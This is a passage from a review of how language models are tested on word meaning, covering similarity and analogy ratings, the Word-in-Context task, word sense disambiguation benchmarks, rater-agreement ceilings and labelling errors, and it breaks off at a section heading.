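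An accuracy of 65% on WiC suggests that BERT's vectors contain information about the word's meaning in each sentence. The probe may add some knowledge instead of reading it from the vectors, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the vectors were static, h₁ and h₂ would be equal whenever the word had the same form in both sentences, and the probe could learn only which words tend to have "yes" as their answer.

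The analogy result is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write five sentences containing each word, then averaged the word's vectors across them. A sentence about Einstein is likely to mention physics, so part of the link between "Einstein" and "physicist" may come from GPT-4's sentences. Training the same probe on GloVe vectors would show how much of the 48% depends on using a contextual model.

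### Asking for a rating

Newer models follow instructions well enough to rate word pairs in place of human raters. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) gave GPT-4 each word pair separately, with instructions as close as possible to those the human raters had received. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.86 on SimLex-999 and 0.81 on the verb pairs of SimVerb-3500. Correlations were lower for some other properties of words, such as iconicity (0.59), which is how much a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "slurp".

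Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, used 67 words for people, animals and objects. Eight people had rated the relatedness of all 2,211 pairs. The researchers ran GPT-4o on the same task 24 times, each time under a different invented name, and averaged its ratings. The average correlated with the human average at 0.74, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for GPT-3.5.

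GloVe's cosines reached 0.64 on these pairs, well ahead of GPT-3.5. On pairs from the same category, such as "cow" and "goat", GloVe even scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (0.80 against 0.78). GPT-4o's advantage came on pairs from different categories, such as "cow" and "phone", where it scored 0.60 and GloVe scored 0.49.

In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five more recent LLMs to rate 659 word pairs that people had rated separately for similarity and relatedness. The figures are Pearson correlations, which use the ratings themselves instead of their ranks, so they aren't directly comparable with the others in this section.

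| Model | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Grok | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Average of the first four | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Of the five models, Grok is the worst at similarity and marginally the best at relatedness. On the same pairs, cosine similarities from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with each word embedded on its own, had Spearman correlations of only 0.35 with the similarity ratings and 0.18 with the relatedness ratings.

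Wording affected these ratings much less than it affected the vectors in Ranjan's experiment. When DeepSeek-V4 gave a reason before its scores instead of after them, its average correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Ogg and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score by 0.02 by removing the invented names from its prompts. Changing GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its output is, moved its score by about 0.01. These effects are all much smaller than the 0.28 that Qwen3 gained from a prompt. However, the researchers tested only a few changes, and Xiao and colleagues chose their prompt using the same 659 pairs on which they report results.

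The instructions also tell the model which relation to judge, and this relation differs between datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, "breakfast" and "dinner" have a similarity of 0.94 in the dataset Xiao and colleagues used and 0.15 in SimLex-999. The first set of raters gave credit for belonging to the same category. The SimLex raters apparently did not, perhaps because one meal can't stand in for the other. An LLM given each dataset's instructions can rate the pair differently, while a static embedding has only one cosine for the pair, which can't match both ratings. Some of GPT-4's lead over word2vec on SimLex-999 (0.86 against 0.44) may therefore come from being told what the raters meant by similarity.

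### How human agreement limits the score

Hill and colleagues described agreement between raters as a ceiling for automatic methods. They wrote in 2014 that models had already reached or passed this ceiling on the older datasets but were well below it on SimLex-999. Two SimLex-999 raters correlate at 0.67 on average. Cohere's model with a prompt (0.69), LLaMA3 with definitions (0.78) and GPT-4 (0.86) have since passed that figure.

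This doesn't mean they judge similarity better than people do. The 0.67 figure compares one person's ratings with another's, while a model's score compares its ratings with the average of many people's, about 50 per pair according to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017). Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each rater, so the average is easier to predict than any single person's ratings.

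A standard formula from test theory shows how large this effect is. Let r be the correlation between two individual raters. The reliability of an average over m raters is

R(m) = m r / (1 + (m − 1) r)

and the expected correlation between an average over m raters and an average over k different raters is √(R(m) × R(k)). With r = 0.67 and k = 50, this gives the following estimates for SimLex-999.

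| Compared with the average of 50 raters | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One other rater | 0.81 |
| Average of two other raters | 0.89 |
| Average of ten other raters | 0.97 |
| A perfect prediction of average opinion | 0.995 |

These figures are approximations because the formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and strictly applies only to Pearson correlations. GPT-4's 0.86 falls between the estimates for one rater and for the average of two. The estimates also show that a perfect model could score close to 1, so 0.67 is not a ceiling for models.

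Ogg and colleagues' data fit the same pattern. Pairs of their human raters correlated at between 0.36 and 0.65, with a median of 0.50. GPT-4o's 0.74 is above that range, but by the formula, one of these people would correlate at about 0.66 with the average of the other seven. In comparisons of single model runs with single people, the highest correlation was 0.63. Many of the models agreed with individual people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

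Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured this directly for four other sets of ratings. He collected new ratings from people, averaged them in groups of different sizes and checked how large a group had to be to match GPT-4's correlation with the published averages. Matching it took more than one person on every dataset, but two were enough on some. In one dataset, people rate how related two uses of an ambiguous word are, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Combining GPT-4's ratings with human ones gave better results than either alone.

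A higher score on SimLex-999 would therefore mean that a model predicts a group's average opinion more closely, which isn't always the same as understanding the words better. A model can match the average without agreeing with any rater, as in the earlier example of split ratings for "bank" and "shore". The models that Ogg and colleagues found closest to the human average also varied much less between runs than people did from one another, so they reproduce the average without the disagreement behind it.

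### Analogy answers that people rate above their own

Asking in words also changes analogy tests, because the model can now give any answer. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six LLMs 846 unfinished analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. They used four wordings of the question and collected 40 answers per model for each analogy. For part of this set, 390 volunteers then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the second pair of words in each completed analogy matched the relation in the first. They didn't rate answers that only one person or one model had given.

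The volunteers rated 1,869 answers that came only from LLMs, and 217 of these (12%) scored higher than the best human answer to the same question. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the models' "shock" scored 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. For "diary is to person as crown is to what?", "monarch" scored 4.00 and "king" 3.50. With only eight to ten raters per analogy, a half-point gap could be chance, so some of the 217 may not be better than the human answers.

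The LLMs' average lead over people was at most 0.18 points, and it came mostly from the weaker answers that some people gave. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model was significantly better than people and two were slightly worse.

The study suggests a problem for tests that score models against an answer key, though it didn't score any model this way itself. If a key contained only the answers people had given, it would count all 217 as mistakes. A model could then lose marks for an answer that people prefer to the listed one, and the loss would look the same as an ordinary error. The risk is greatest for loose relations and small for plurals, capitals and simple opposites, where nearly everyone agrees on the answer.

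A fixed answer key can also exclude a second reasonable reading. Given "diary is to person as biography is to what?", people answered "author" and LLMs answered "subject". Both fit, because the person can be seen as the diary's writer or as the one it is about. Keys also go out of date. In the original study, people completed "Everest is to mountain as Charles is to what?" with "prince", but the answer should now be "king".

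These models also reverse the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found in older ones, since they answer well but their vectors are a poor guide to their answers. Liu and colleagues measured how similar the direction from a to b was to the direction from c to d. In GloVe, this similarity predicted people's ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.19. In four of the LLMs, the coefficient was between 0.03 and 0.09 for vectors taken from words on their own, and vectors taken from the full analogy predicted the ratings even less well. The two experiments aren't equivalent, because a trained probe might find information that a simple comparison of directions misses. Still, a low analogy score from an LLM's vectors is a poor measure of how well the model completes analogies.

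### Have the models seen the ratings?

The SimLex-999 ratings were on the web well before GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model's score of 0.86 could partly reflect memorized ratings, a problem called contamination.

Trott reports in his later paper that he tested for contamination and found no evidence of it in the datasets he used. This makes wholesale copying less likely, but it is weaker evidence against partial influence. A model might have learned from the published ratings which pairs people consider similar without being able to reproduce the list.

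His iconicity results are more persuasive. The human ratings were published in 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended, yet GPT-4 agreed with their averages better than individual raters did. It can therefore produce humanlike ratings without having seen the human ones. This doesn't prove that it did so on SimLex-999. Nor is the lower iconicity score (0.59) a sign that GPT-4 had seen the other datasets in training, because iconicity is a different and possibly harder judgement.

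The other studies contain partial checks. Liu and colleagues report that 59% of the distinct answers that only models produced had never come from a person given the same question, and argue that the models were therefore probably not copying. This is consistent with many of those answers being good, but the models may still have seen the common answers before.

WordNet raises a similar problem for Xu and colleagues, because LLaMA3 could have memorized its definitions. They had GPT-3.5 write three new definitions for each of 1,854 everyday objects, and LLaMA3 named the objects about as consistently from these as from WordNet's. Exact recall of WordNet's definitions therefore can't explain its success at naming the objects. However, they didn't run this check on the similarity scores for SimLex-999.

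The clearest test for contamination would use new word pairs, with ratings that people gave after the model's training data ended. Collecting new ratings for the old pairs wouldn't be enough, because a memorised average from 2014 would predict those well too. Until someone runs such a test on a given chatbot, contamination may give it an unfair advantage over older embeddings such as word2vec, because it can repeat ratings it has read, while word2vec's similarity scores are cosines between word vectors.

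## Tests that show the word in a sentence

The obvious way to test whether a model uses context is to present the word in a sentence. Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012) did this for similarity ratings in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*. They point out that "bat" means different things in "he swings the baseball bat" and "the bat flies", and that it is unclear how raters deal with this when they see the word alone.

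### Similarity ratings with sentences

Huang and colleagues' dataset, Stanford Contextual Word Similarity (SCWS), contains 2,003 word pairs, with a Wikipedia passage for each word. They picked words of varying frequency and ambiguity, chose one WordNet sense of each at random, and paired the word with another related to that sense. If a word had more than five senses, its partner could be the same word in a different sense, which produced 241 same-word pairs. Ten crowd workers rated each pair.

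The dataset suits models with several vectors per word because the passage indicates how much weight each vector should get. In the earlier toy model, the similarity between "bank" and "shore" is 1 for the river sense and 0 for the finance sense. If a passage makes the river sense 90% likely, the weighted similarity is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it makes the finance sense 90% likely, the weighted similarity is 0.1. Without a passage, equal weights give 0.5.

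Huang and colleagues' model reached a correlation of 0.586 on SCWS with one vector per word, 0.628 with ten equally weighted vectors, and 0.657 with ten vectors weighted using the passages. Most of the improvement came from having more vectors, and using the passages added only 0.03.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, gave two reasons for replacing SCWS. The first was that models had passed the human ceiling. Word2vec scores 0.65, while two raters correlate at 0.35 on average and one rater correlates with the average of the others at 0.52. Treating agreement between raters as a ceiling is the same mistake as treating 0.67 as the ceiling for SimLex-999. By the formula in the previous part, a perfect prediction of the average rating from ten raters who correlate at 0.35 would score about 0.92, so SCWS still had plenty of room for better models.

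Their second reason is much better. A model can do well on SCWS without using the context it includes. Word2vec ignores the passages, yet its score of 0.65 equals the best that Huang and colleagues got by using them. It can do this because about nine in ten pairs consist of two different words, which a model can compare without reading anything else. The same-word pairs lower its score only a little, because a static embedding gives each of them a cosine of 1 and raters also scored them high, with an average of 6.8 out of 10, against 3.6 for the whole dataset.

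### The same word in two sentences

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed this shortcut in their Word-in-Context dataset (WiC) by building each item from two sentences that contain the same noun or verb. The task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, the "bed" of a river and the "bed" someone sleeps in count as different meanings, while a two-hour "window" of clear weather and a "window" of time to catch thieves count as the same.

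The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of verbs. A pair is labelled True if both examples use the word in the same dictionary sense and False otherwise. WordNet has more than 40 senses of "run", many of them nearly identical, so Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados dropped pairs whose senses were close neighbours in WordNet or belonged to the same broad category. The test set has 1,400 pairs, half of them True.

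People who labelled samples of the test set without a dictionary agreed with its labels 80% of the time. On a sample of the dropped pairs, they agreed 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. The test's makers treat 80% as an estimate of the upper limit of human performance, but say people would have done substantially better with the sense definitions in front of them. The 80% is therefore roughly how well people can guess how a dictionary separates a word's senses.

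A static embedding has the same vector for the word in both sentences, so it can't separate True from False. WiC can therefore measure whether a model uses context, which the similarity and analogy datasets can't. But a program can ignore the word and compare the sentences. A method that averages the static word2vec vectors of all the words in each sentence got 58.7% right, slightly more than ELMo's contextual vectors for the word (57.7%). BERT's vectors, compared using a cutoff on their cosine similarity, got 65.5%. A score in the high fifties could therefore come from detecting that the two sentences have different topics, such as rivers and bedrooms.

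### Chance-level scores and their explanations

WiC became widely known as part of SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of language-understanding tests that researchers ran on most new language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 did well on much of SuperGLUE but got 49.4% on WiC with 32 worked examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that several other phrasings of the prompt did no better and suggests that the model is weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences.

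*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives results for GPT-3, MT-NLG (a model three times the size of GPT-3), and a version of T5 trained on the task.

| Model | No examples | One example | Several examples | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.3% | – |
| MT-NLG | 48.6% | 51.3% | 58.5% | – |
| T5 | – | – | – | 77.9% |

GPT-3's score of zero almost certainly comes from the way the answers were collected or scored. Half the pairs are True, so guessing or giving the same answer every time gets about 50%. A model with no understanding of words would need extraordinary luck to get every pair wrong. The 55.3% is also weak evidence, because it comes from the development set, the data set aside for trying out settings. The score on the test set was the 49.4% mentioned above.

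*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) recounts that GPT-3's developers had suggested it might have scored at chance because it predicts text from left to right, and that a model using context on both sides might do better. Chinchilla, a later model from DeepMind, also stayed at chance when given one example. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored clearly above chance, although it too works from left to right. A smaller version of PaLM had not, so Wei and colleagues attribute the change to scale. They list WiC among the "emergent" abilities, which they define as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

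Scale may explain when models started to answer correctly, but "absent" is too strong. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had already got 65.5% by applying a cosine cutoff to vectors from BERT, which is a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size. Much of the relevant information was available in small models long before prompts could extract it. Parameter count also doesn't fully explain the scores, because MT-NLG was nearly as large as PaLM but got only 51.3% with one example.

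To explain low WiC scores, researchers thus suspected first that models were weak at comparing sentences, then that they had the wrong design, and finally that they were too small. All three explanations assume that the model's answers address the same question as the labels. Later work on more capable models examined the answers more closely. In *Reassessing Semantic Knowledge Encoded in Large Language Models through the Word-in-Context Task*, Hayashi had GPT-3 and GPT-4 describe how a word's meaning differed between the two sentences, then trained a classifier on the descriptions. With GPT-4's descriptions, the classifier did slightly worse than GPT-4 did when answering directly.

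### Is WiC a disguised choice between listed senses?

An older task, word sense disambiguation (WSD), supplies a sentence and a list of a word's senses, and the program picks the sense that fits. Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *WiC = TSV = WSD*, argue that WiC is the same problem in another form. If C₁ and C₂ are two sentences containing the word w, then

WiC(C₁, C₂, w) = True exactly when WSD(C₁, w) = WSD(C₂, w)

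A program that can choose senses can solve WiC by choosing the word's sense in each sentence and checking whether the two match. A WiC program can also be used to choose senses. To find the sense of "bank" in a sentence, one can write an example sentence for every listed sense and use the program to check which example uses "bank" in the same way.

The argument depends on an assumption Hauer and Kondrak call the sense-meaning hypothesis, which holds that two uses of a word have the same meaning exactly when they fall under the same WordNet sense. WiC can't test this because its labels come from dictionary senses. They instead used MCL-WiC, a later dataset whose annotators picked sentences by hand and consulted several dictionaries. They calculated that, if the hypothesis holds, a WSD program that chooses the right sense about 80% of the time should get 77.9% of the English pairs right, and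 the program they tested got 78.5%.

The reverse conversion worked less well. A WiC program should find a match for exactly one of a word's senses, but it did so for only 48 of 455 words in sentences. Choosing the best-scoring sense gave 47.9% accuracy. Hauer and Kondrak treat this as support for their view because they had expected 34%, the chance of judging all of a word's senses correctly when words have 8.5 senses on average (0.88^8.5). That figure is easy to exceed, since the best-scoring sense can be right even when several of the other judgements are wrong.

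Hauer and Kondrak also assigned WordNet senses by hand to the words in 60 pairs, and the resulting answers matched the labels for 55. They attribute the other five mismatches to errors in the data. One of the five pairs uses "campaign", which is labelled in MCL-WiC as having the same meaning in an election campaign and a campaign to change behaviour. Hauer and Kondrak call the label an error because the Oxford English Dictionary separates the two meanings. But people can understand both sentences without separating them. If every such disagreement counts as an error in the data, hardly any pair could refute the hypothesis.

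The equation is still correct if both sides use the same list of senses. A model answering a WiC question has to supply its own list, and nothing in the question indicates how finely to divide the word's meanings.

### The "club" example

*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this missing information causes many of the errors LLMs make on WiC. Its main example is the word "club". In one sentence, someone joins a tennis club, and in the other, a club votes to raise its membership fees. The dataset labels the pair True because both clubs are organisations. An LLM answered False, on the grounds that the first is a sports or social club and the second a decision-making body.

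The answer depends on the list of senses. The finer list below is invented to match the model's distinction.

| Uses of "club" | Organisation; weapon | Social club; governing body; weapon |
|---|---|---|
| joining a tennis club, a club voting on fees | same | different |
| joining a tennis club, carrying a wooden club | different | different |

A model that understands every sentence but divides senses more finely than the dataset can judge two uses to be different when the dataset counts them as the same, but never the reverse. It will therefore make mistakes only on pairs labelled True (same sense). A model that confuses senses at random would also make mistakes on pairs labelled False (different senses).

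The models' errors look much more like the first kind. On Zhou and colleagues' coarse dataset, with a plain question and no list of senses, the models correctly answered 94.0% of the pairs labelled False but only 55.8% of those labelled True. Nearly all the lost accuracy is on the pairs labelled True, so the average of the two scores, 74.9%, could be misread as mediocre understanding overall. The pattern doesn't prove that granularity is the cause, because a model that tends to answer "False" when unsure would produce it too.

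### Six models with and without a list of senses

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a list of the word's senses along with the two sentences. They used a large and a small model from each of three families. The Llama 3 models have 70 and 8 billion parameters, as do the DeepSeek models, which are versions of Llama trained to reason. The third pair is Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B. All six can be downloaded and are far behind the best current models.

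The coarse dataset has 2,798 pairs of sentences for 20 nouns with clearly separate senses, such as "bank", "spring" and "crane". The fine one has 1,185 pairs for 924 nouns and verbs, with examples and senses from WordNet. In the fine dataset, "room for improvement" and "room to pass" count as different meanings because one is an opportunity and the other a space. Zhou and colleagues made new pairs in case the models had memorised WiC. This worry was reasonable, because Hauer and Kondrak had found that looking up WiC's sentences in WordNet, and guessing when the lookup failed, gives the right answer for 76.1% of the test set without any understanding of the words. But the new pairs also use WordNet's example sentences, so a model that had memorised WordNet could still have an advantage.

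Each model answered with and without the list, and either directly or after stating what the word meant in each sentence. The table gives average accuracy over the six models. The last row shows results for ordinary WSD, where the model chooses the sense of a word in a single sentence.

| Task | No list, direct | No list, reasoning | List, direct | List, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pairs | 74.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
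| Fine pairs | 67.7% | 66.8% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Coarse senses, one sentence | – | – | 86.3% | 92.7% |

The list raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 comparisons between matching settings. Both exceptions were Mistral 7B with reasoning, whose accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.5% on the coarse pairs. Reasoning raised average accuracy on the coarse pairs but slightly lowered it on the fine ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model asked to explain itself looks for differences between the two sentences and treats small ones as differences in meaning.

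The list of senses could have improved accuracy in two ways. It shows how finely to divide a word's meanings, but it also contains definitions, which may have taught the model something about the word. Listing senses that are too fine for the dataset could separate the two effects. If granularity matters, such a list should lower accuracy on the coarse pairs, even though it gives the model more information.

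The wording of the prompts is another possible cause. The prompt with a list first asked whether the word's meaning was "similar" in the two sentences, while the prompt without one asked whether the word referred to "the same meaning". Both then defined True as having the same meaning, so the effect may be small. But "similar" invites more True answers, and the models' main error was answering True too rarely. Hayashi (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Capability to Identify Lexical Semantic Equivalence*, varied this part of the WiC question, using adjectives such as "the same" and "different". Zhou and colleagues' comparison would be cleaner if both prompts used the same wording.

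### Comparing two uses, or choosing two senses

The models scored 92.7% when choosing a sense for one sentence and 84.9% when comparing two, with the same list and with reasoning in both cases. Zhou and colleagues take the gap as evidence that comparing uses is harder than recognising senses. Some gap is inevitable, though, because a pair gives the model two chances to go wrong. For a word with two senses and independent errors, a model that chooses correctly with probability p gets a pair right with probability

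p² + (1 − p)²

since two wrong choices cancel out. For p = 0.927 this is about 0.86. Words with more senses give somewhat higher figures, because a single wrong choice is less likely to make two different senses look the same.

Another of their experiments allows a direct check. The models chose the word's sense in each sentence separately, and a program compared the two choices, as in Hauer and Kondrak's equation. All figures are for the coarse pairs.

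| Model | No list, direct | List, reasoning | Senses chosen separately, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85.5% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.9% | 83.5% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 86.3% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 83.2% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.2% | 84.2% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.0% | 61.5% | 82.3% |

Mistral 7B scores more than 20 points higher when it makes separate choices and the program compares them. The other five models average 89.6% when they compare the uses themselves and 90.5% when the program does it. For these five, comparing the uses seems to add almost no difficulty once the model has the list. This fits Zhou and colleagues' main argument better than their claim that comparing adds a difficulty of its own.

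"Club" remains difficult with the list. With the list and reasoning, the two largest models got 73% and 76% of its pairs right, about 20 points below their averages and lower than for any other word. Even on single sentences, no model chose the right sense of "club" more than 83% of the time. The dataset's three senses of the word may be hard to tell apart.

### People check the errors

Zhou and colleagues also asked annotators to examine 260 answers that counted as errors. The annotators first judged each pair for themselves, then saw the model's answer and its reasoning.

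| Verdict | Coarse pairs | Fine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 39 | 76 |
| It misidentified a sense | 54 | 19 |
| It understood both uses but gave the wrong answer | 21 | 33 |
| Other or undecided | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 140 |

On the fine pairs, annotators agreed with the model's answer rather than the label in 54% of cases and found that the model had misunderstood a word in 14%. On the coarse pairs, misunderstood words were the largest group. Annotators also marked answers that drew distinctions too finely (32 coarse pairs and 31 fine pairs) or too coarsely (no coarse pairs and 14 fine pairs).

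These figures suggest the score on the fine pairs is far too low. With reasoning, the models got about 69% of them right on average. If 54% of the remaining 31%, which were marked wrong, were in fact right, the true figure would be about 86%. That is an upper estimate, because nobody rechecked the answers marked correct, and some of those must match a faulty label. The annotators also had no official guidance on how finely to separate senses, and a fluent explanation may have made an answer more convincing to them. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) reports that LLMs explain the meaning of a word in its sentence with up to 98% accuracy, which would be hard to reconcile with scores around 70% if those scores measured understanding alone.

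Unstated granularity affects people too. WiC's annotators worked without dictionaries and agreed 80% of the time. MCL-WiC's annotators had dictionaries and agreed almost perfectly (0.968 after correcting for chance), and the best program reached 93.3% on MCL-WiC's English pairs. MCL-WiC's sentences were also chosen by hand and may be clearer, so the dictionaries may not explain all of the difference.

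Models can also miss distinctions between senses. Sheffield, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Is It JUST Semantics?*, asked ten open models whether "just" was used in the same way in two sentences. In "Betsy just eats chicken nuggets" it means "only", while in "This pumpkin bisque is just delicious!" it adds emphasis. The models clearly separated the senses of "bat" and "bank", and most also separated the adjective "just" ("a just ruler") from the other uses, but they mostly failed to separate the subtler uses that linguists distinguish. The question didn't specify how finely to divide the senses. However, the models also did poorly on film subtitles when the prompt included definitions and examples of every sense, which suggests that they couldn't apply the distinctions even when given them.

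### Does WiC still rank models correctly?

A test with flawed labels can still rank models correctly if the flaws lower all their scores by about the same amount. Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues (2026) rely on this when they use WiC as the standard for judging their new test, *SemBench*. SemBench works in three steps and needs only a dictionary and a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector.

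1. The LLM receives a word and the definition of one of its senses, d, and writes a sentence using the word in that sense.
2. The LLM then receives only the word, its part of speech and the new sentence, and writes a definition, d′.
3. The encoder compares d′ with the original definition and with the definition of another sense of the same word, d*.

The answer is correct if

sim(d′, d) > sim(d′, d*)

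A model might receive the river definition of "bank", write a sentence about fishing from a bank, and then define the word as it is used in that sentence. It passes if its definition is closer to the dictionary's river sense than to the financial one. Scoring only requires deciding which of two definitions is nearer, not whether two uses count as the same, so granularity is a much smaller problem.

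Zubillaga and colleagues tested 12 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models' scores on SemBench and English WiC correlate at ρ = 0.93. SemBench scores range from 67.0% to 93.9% and WiC scores only from 57.4% to 70.6%, so SemBench separates the models more clearly. A variant of SemBench that starts from the dictionary's own example sentences correlates with WiC at 0.91.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two tests use mostly the same method. Zubillaga and colleagues had each model define the word in each of the two sentences, instead of asking it WiC's question directly. The same encoder then compared the definitions, and a cosine above 0.5 counted as "same meaning". A model that writes definitions the encoder handles well will do well on both tests, regardless of its other knowledge of words. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same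 answer format tend to agree, so such a correlation should be interpreted cautiously.

The cutoff of 0.5 also sets the granularity, since a higher cutoff would count more pairs as different. Zubillaga and colleagues chose 0.5 because it lies halfway between 0, which they interpret as unrelated, and 1. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had instead tuned their cutoff on WiC's development set. A badly placed cutoff would lower every model's WiC score, which may partly explain why the scores are so close together.

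Model size could also explain why the two tests agree. In the published scores, parameter count correlates with WiC at 0.80 and with SemBench at 0.66. Holding it constant lowers the correlation between the two tests from 0.93 to about 0.89, so size alone doesn't explain the agreement. But parameter count is a crude measure of general ability. On SemBench, for example, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters beats Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

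Tests that share a method don't necessarily agree, either. With the same encoder and procedure, SemBench's correlation with WiC was 0.77 in Spanish and 0.66 in Basque, where most models scored close to chance on WiC. Scoring WiC from direct answers, or using a different encoder for each test, could show how much of the English correlation depends on the method. Zubillaga and colleagues name their reliance on a single encoder as a limitation.

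The Basque results are better evidence that SemBench is valid than the correlation is. Latxa is Llama 3.1 with additional training in Basque, so it should score higher than the original on a valid test of Basque word meaning.

| Model | SemBench, Basque | WiC, Basque | SemBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 52.6% | 87.9% |
| Latxa 8B | 63.4% | 51.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 55.7% | 93.1% |
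| Latxa 70B | 73.6% | 56.7% | 92.7% |

On SemBench, Latxa is ahead in Basque at both sizes and behind in English, as one would expect. On the Basque WiC, the smaller Latxa is behind and the larger one is ahead by a single point. Cronbach and Meehl wanted test scores to match this kind of prediction, and SemBench's scores do so here, but not those from WiC, the test chosen as the standard.

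## Choosing a listed sense: corrected labels and current models

In a Word-in-Context question, a model has to guess how finely the dataset divides a word's meanings. Word sense disambiguation (WSD) avoids this by giving the model a list of definitions to pick from, normally WordNet's.

Like WiC, this task can measure use of context. On the latest version of the standard English test, a program that ignores the sentence and always picks the first sense listed in WordNet gets 61.6% right. The best LLMs get about 95%. At that level, errors in the answer key can affect scores as much as the models' own errors.

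### The standard English test

The Senseval and SemEval competitions produced collections of English text in which people had labelled words with WordNet senses. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) trace the later history of these collections in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. In 2017, Alessandro Raganato and colleagues combined five of them into a test with 7,253 labelled words, which became the standard. The usual baseline gives each word its most frequent sense in SemCor, a larger collection of labelled text, and scores 65.2% on this test.

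Navigli (2026) reports in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* that systems struggled to reach 70% before neural networks. The best had passed 80% by 2020, but most published results then stayed between 79% and 83% for years. These specialised systems learn from SemCor's 226,036 labelled words. One of them, BEM, computes a vector for the word in its sentence and a vector for each definition, then picks the definition whose vector has the highest dot product with the word's. Two others, ESCHER and ConSeC, process the sentence and the definitions together.

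In 2022, Marco Maru and colleagues published a corrected version of the test. A linguist changed the labels that seemed wrong. The team also dropped words with only one sense, which no system can get wrong, and the SemEval-2007 collection, which researchers normally use for tuning. That left 4,917 items. Because so many easy items are gone, scores on this version aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

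Maru and colleagues also released two smaller sets. The hardEN set contains 476 items that every specialised system they tried got wrong. The 42D set contains 370 items from 42 subject areas, and the right answer is never the sense that WordNet lists first.

### GPT-4o and the specialised systems

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi and colleagues ran 16 LLMs on these sets. They asked each model to copy the right definition from the list, and a program matched the answer to the listed definition that shared the most words with it. The scores are F1, which equals accuracy when a system answers every item.

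| System | 2022 test | hardEN | 42D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 45.6 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 39.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 7.4 | 56.6 |
| ESCHER | 81.6 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| BEM | 79.5 | 0.0 | 53.2 |

GPT-4o and ConSeC are level on the main test, but Meconi and colleagues conclude from hardEN and 42D that LLMs are more robust than specialised systems. HardEN is poor evidence for this because it is made of the specialised systems' mistakes, so they score near zero on it, as GPT-4o would on a set of its own mistakes. On the rest of the main test, ConSeC leads GPT-4o by 88.5 to 85.0. GPT-4o's 20-point lead over ConSeC on 42D is more convincing, since 42D's items come from a range of subjects and not from any system's errors.

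The scores also depended on the prompt. Across the 20 prompts the researchers tried on the SemEval-2007 collection, the average over six models ranged from 58.6 to 63.9. The order of the definitions mattered too. WordNet lists a word's more common senses first, so a model that favours early options scores higher with the normal order. Shuffling the definitions lowered GPT-4o's score by one point, but lowered that of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, from 56.3 to 40.4.

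An expert in word meaning answered 400 randomly chosen items from the main test and got 91.25% right, against 82.5% for GPT-4o. A second expert, who didn't know which errors were whose, then sorted them into serious errors and borderline ones that came from fine distinctions in WordNet.

| | Correct | Borderline errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 365 | 33 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 330 | 45 | 25 |

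Fine distinctions account for most of the errors made by both the expert and GPT-4o, but for only about a third of the gap between them. GPT-4o made 12 more borderline errors than the expert and 23 more serious ones. If borderline answers counted as correct, the expert would score 99.5% and GPT-4o 93.8%. In one sentence a stranger "started to cross the street", and GPT-4o chose the sense of "start" that means jumping in surprise.

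### Reviewing the labels that GPT-5.5 disputed

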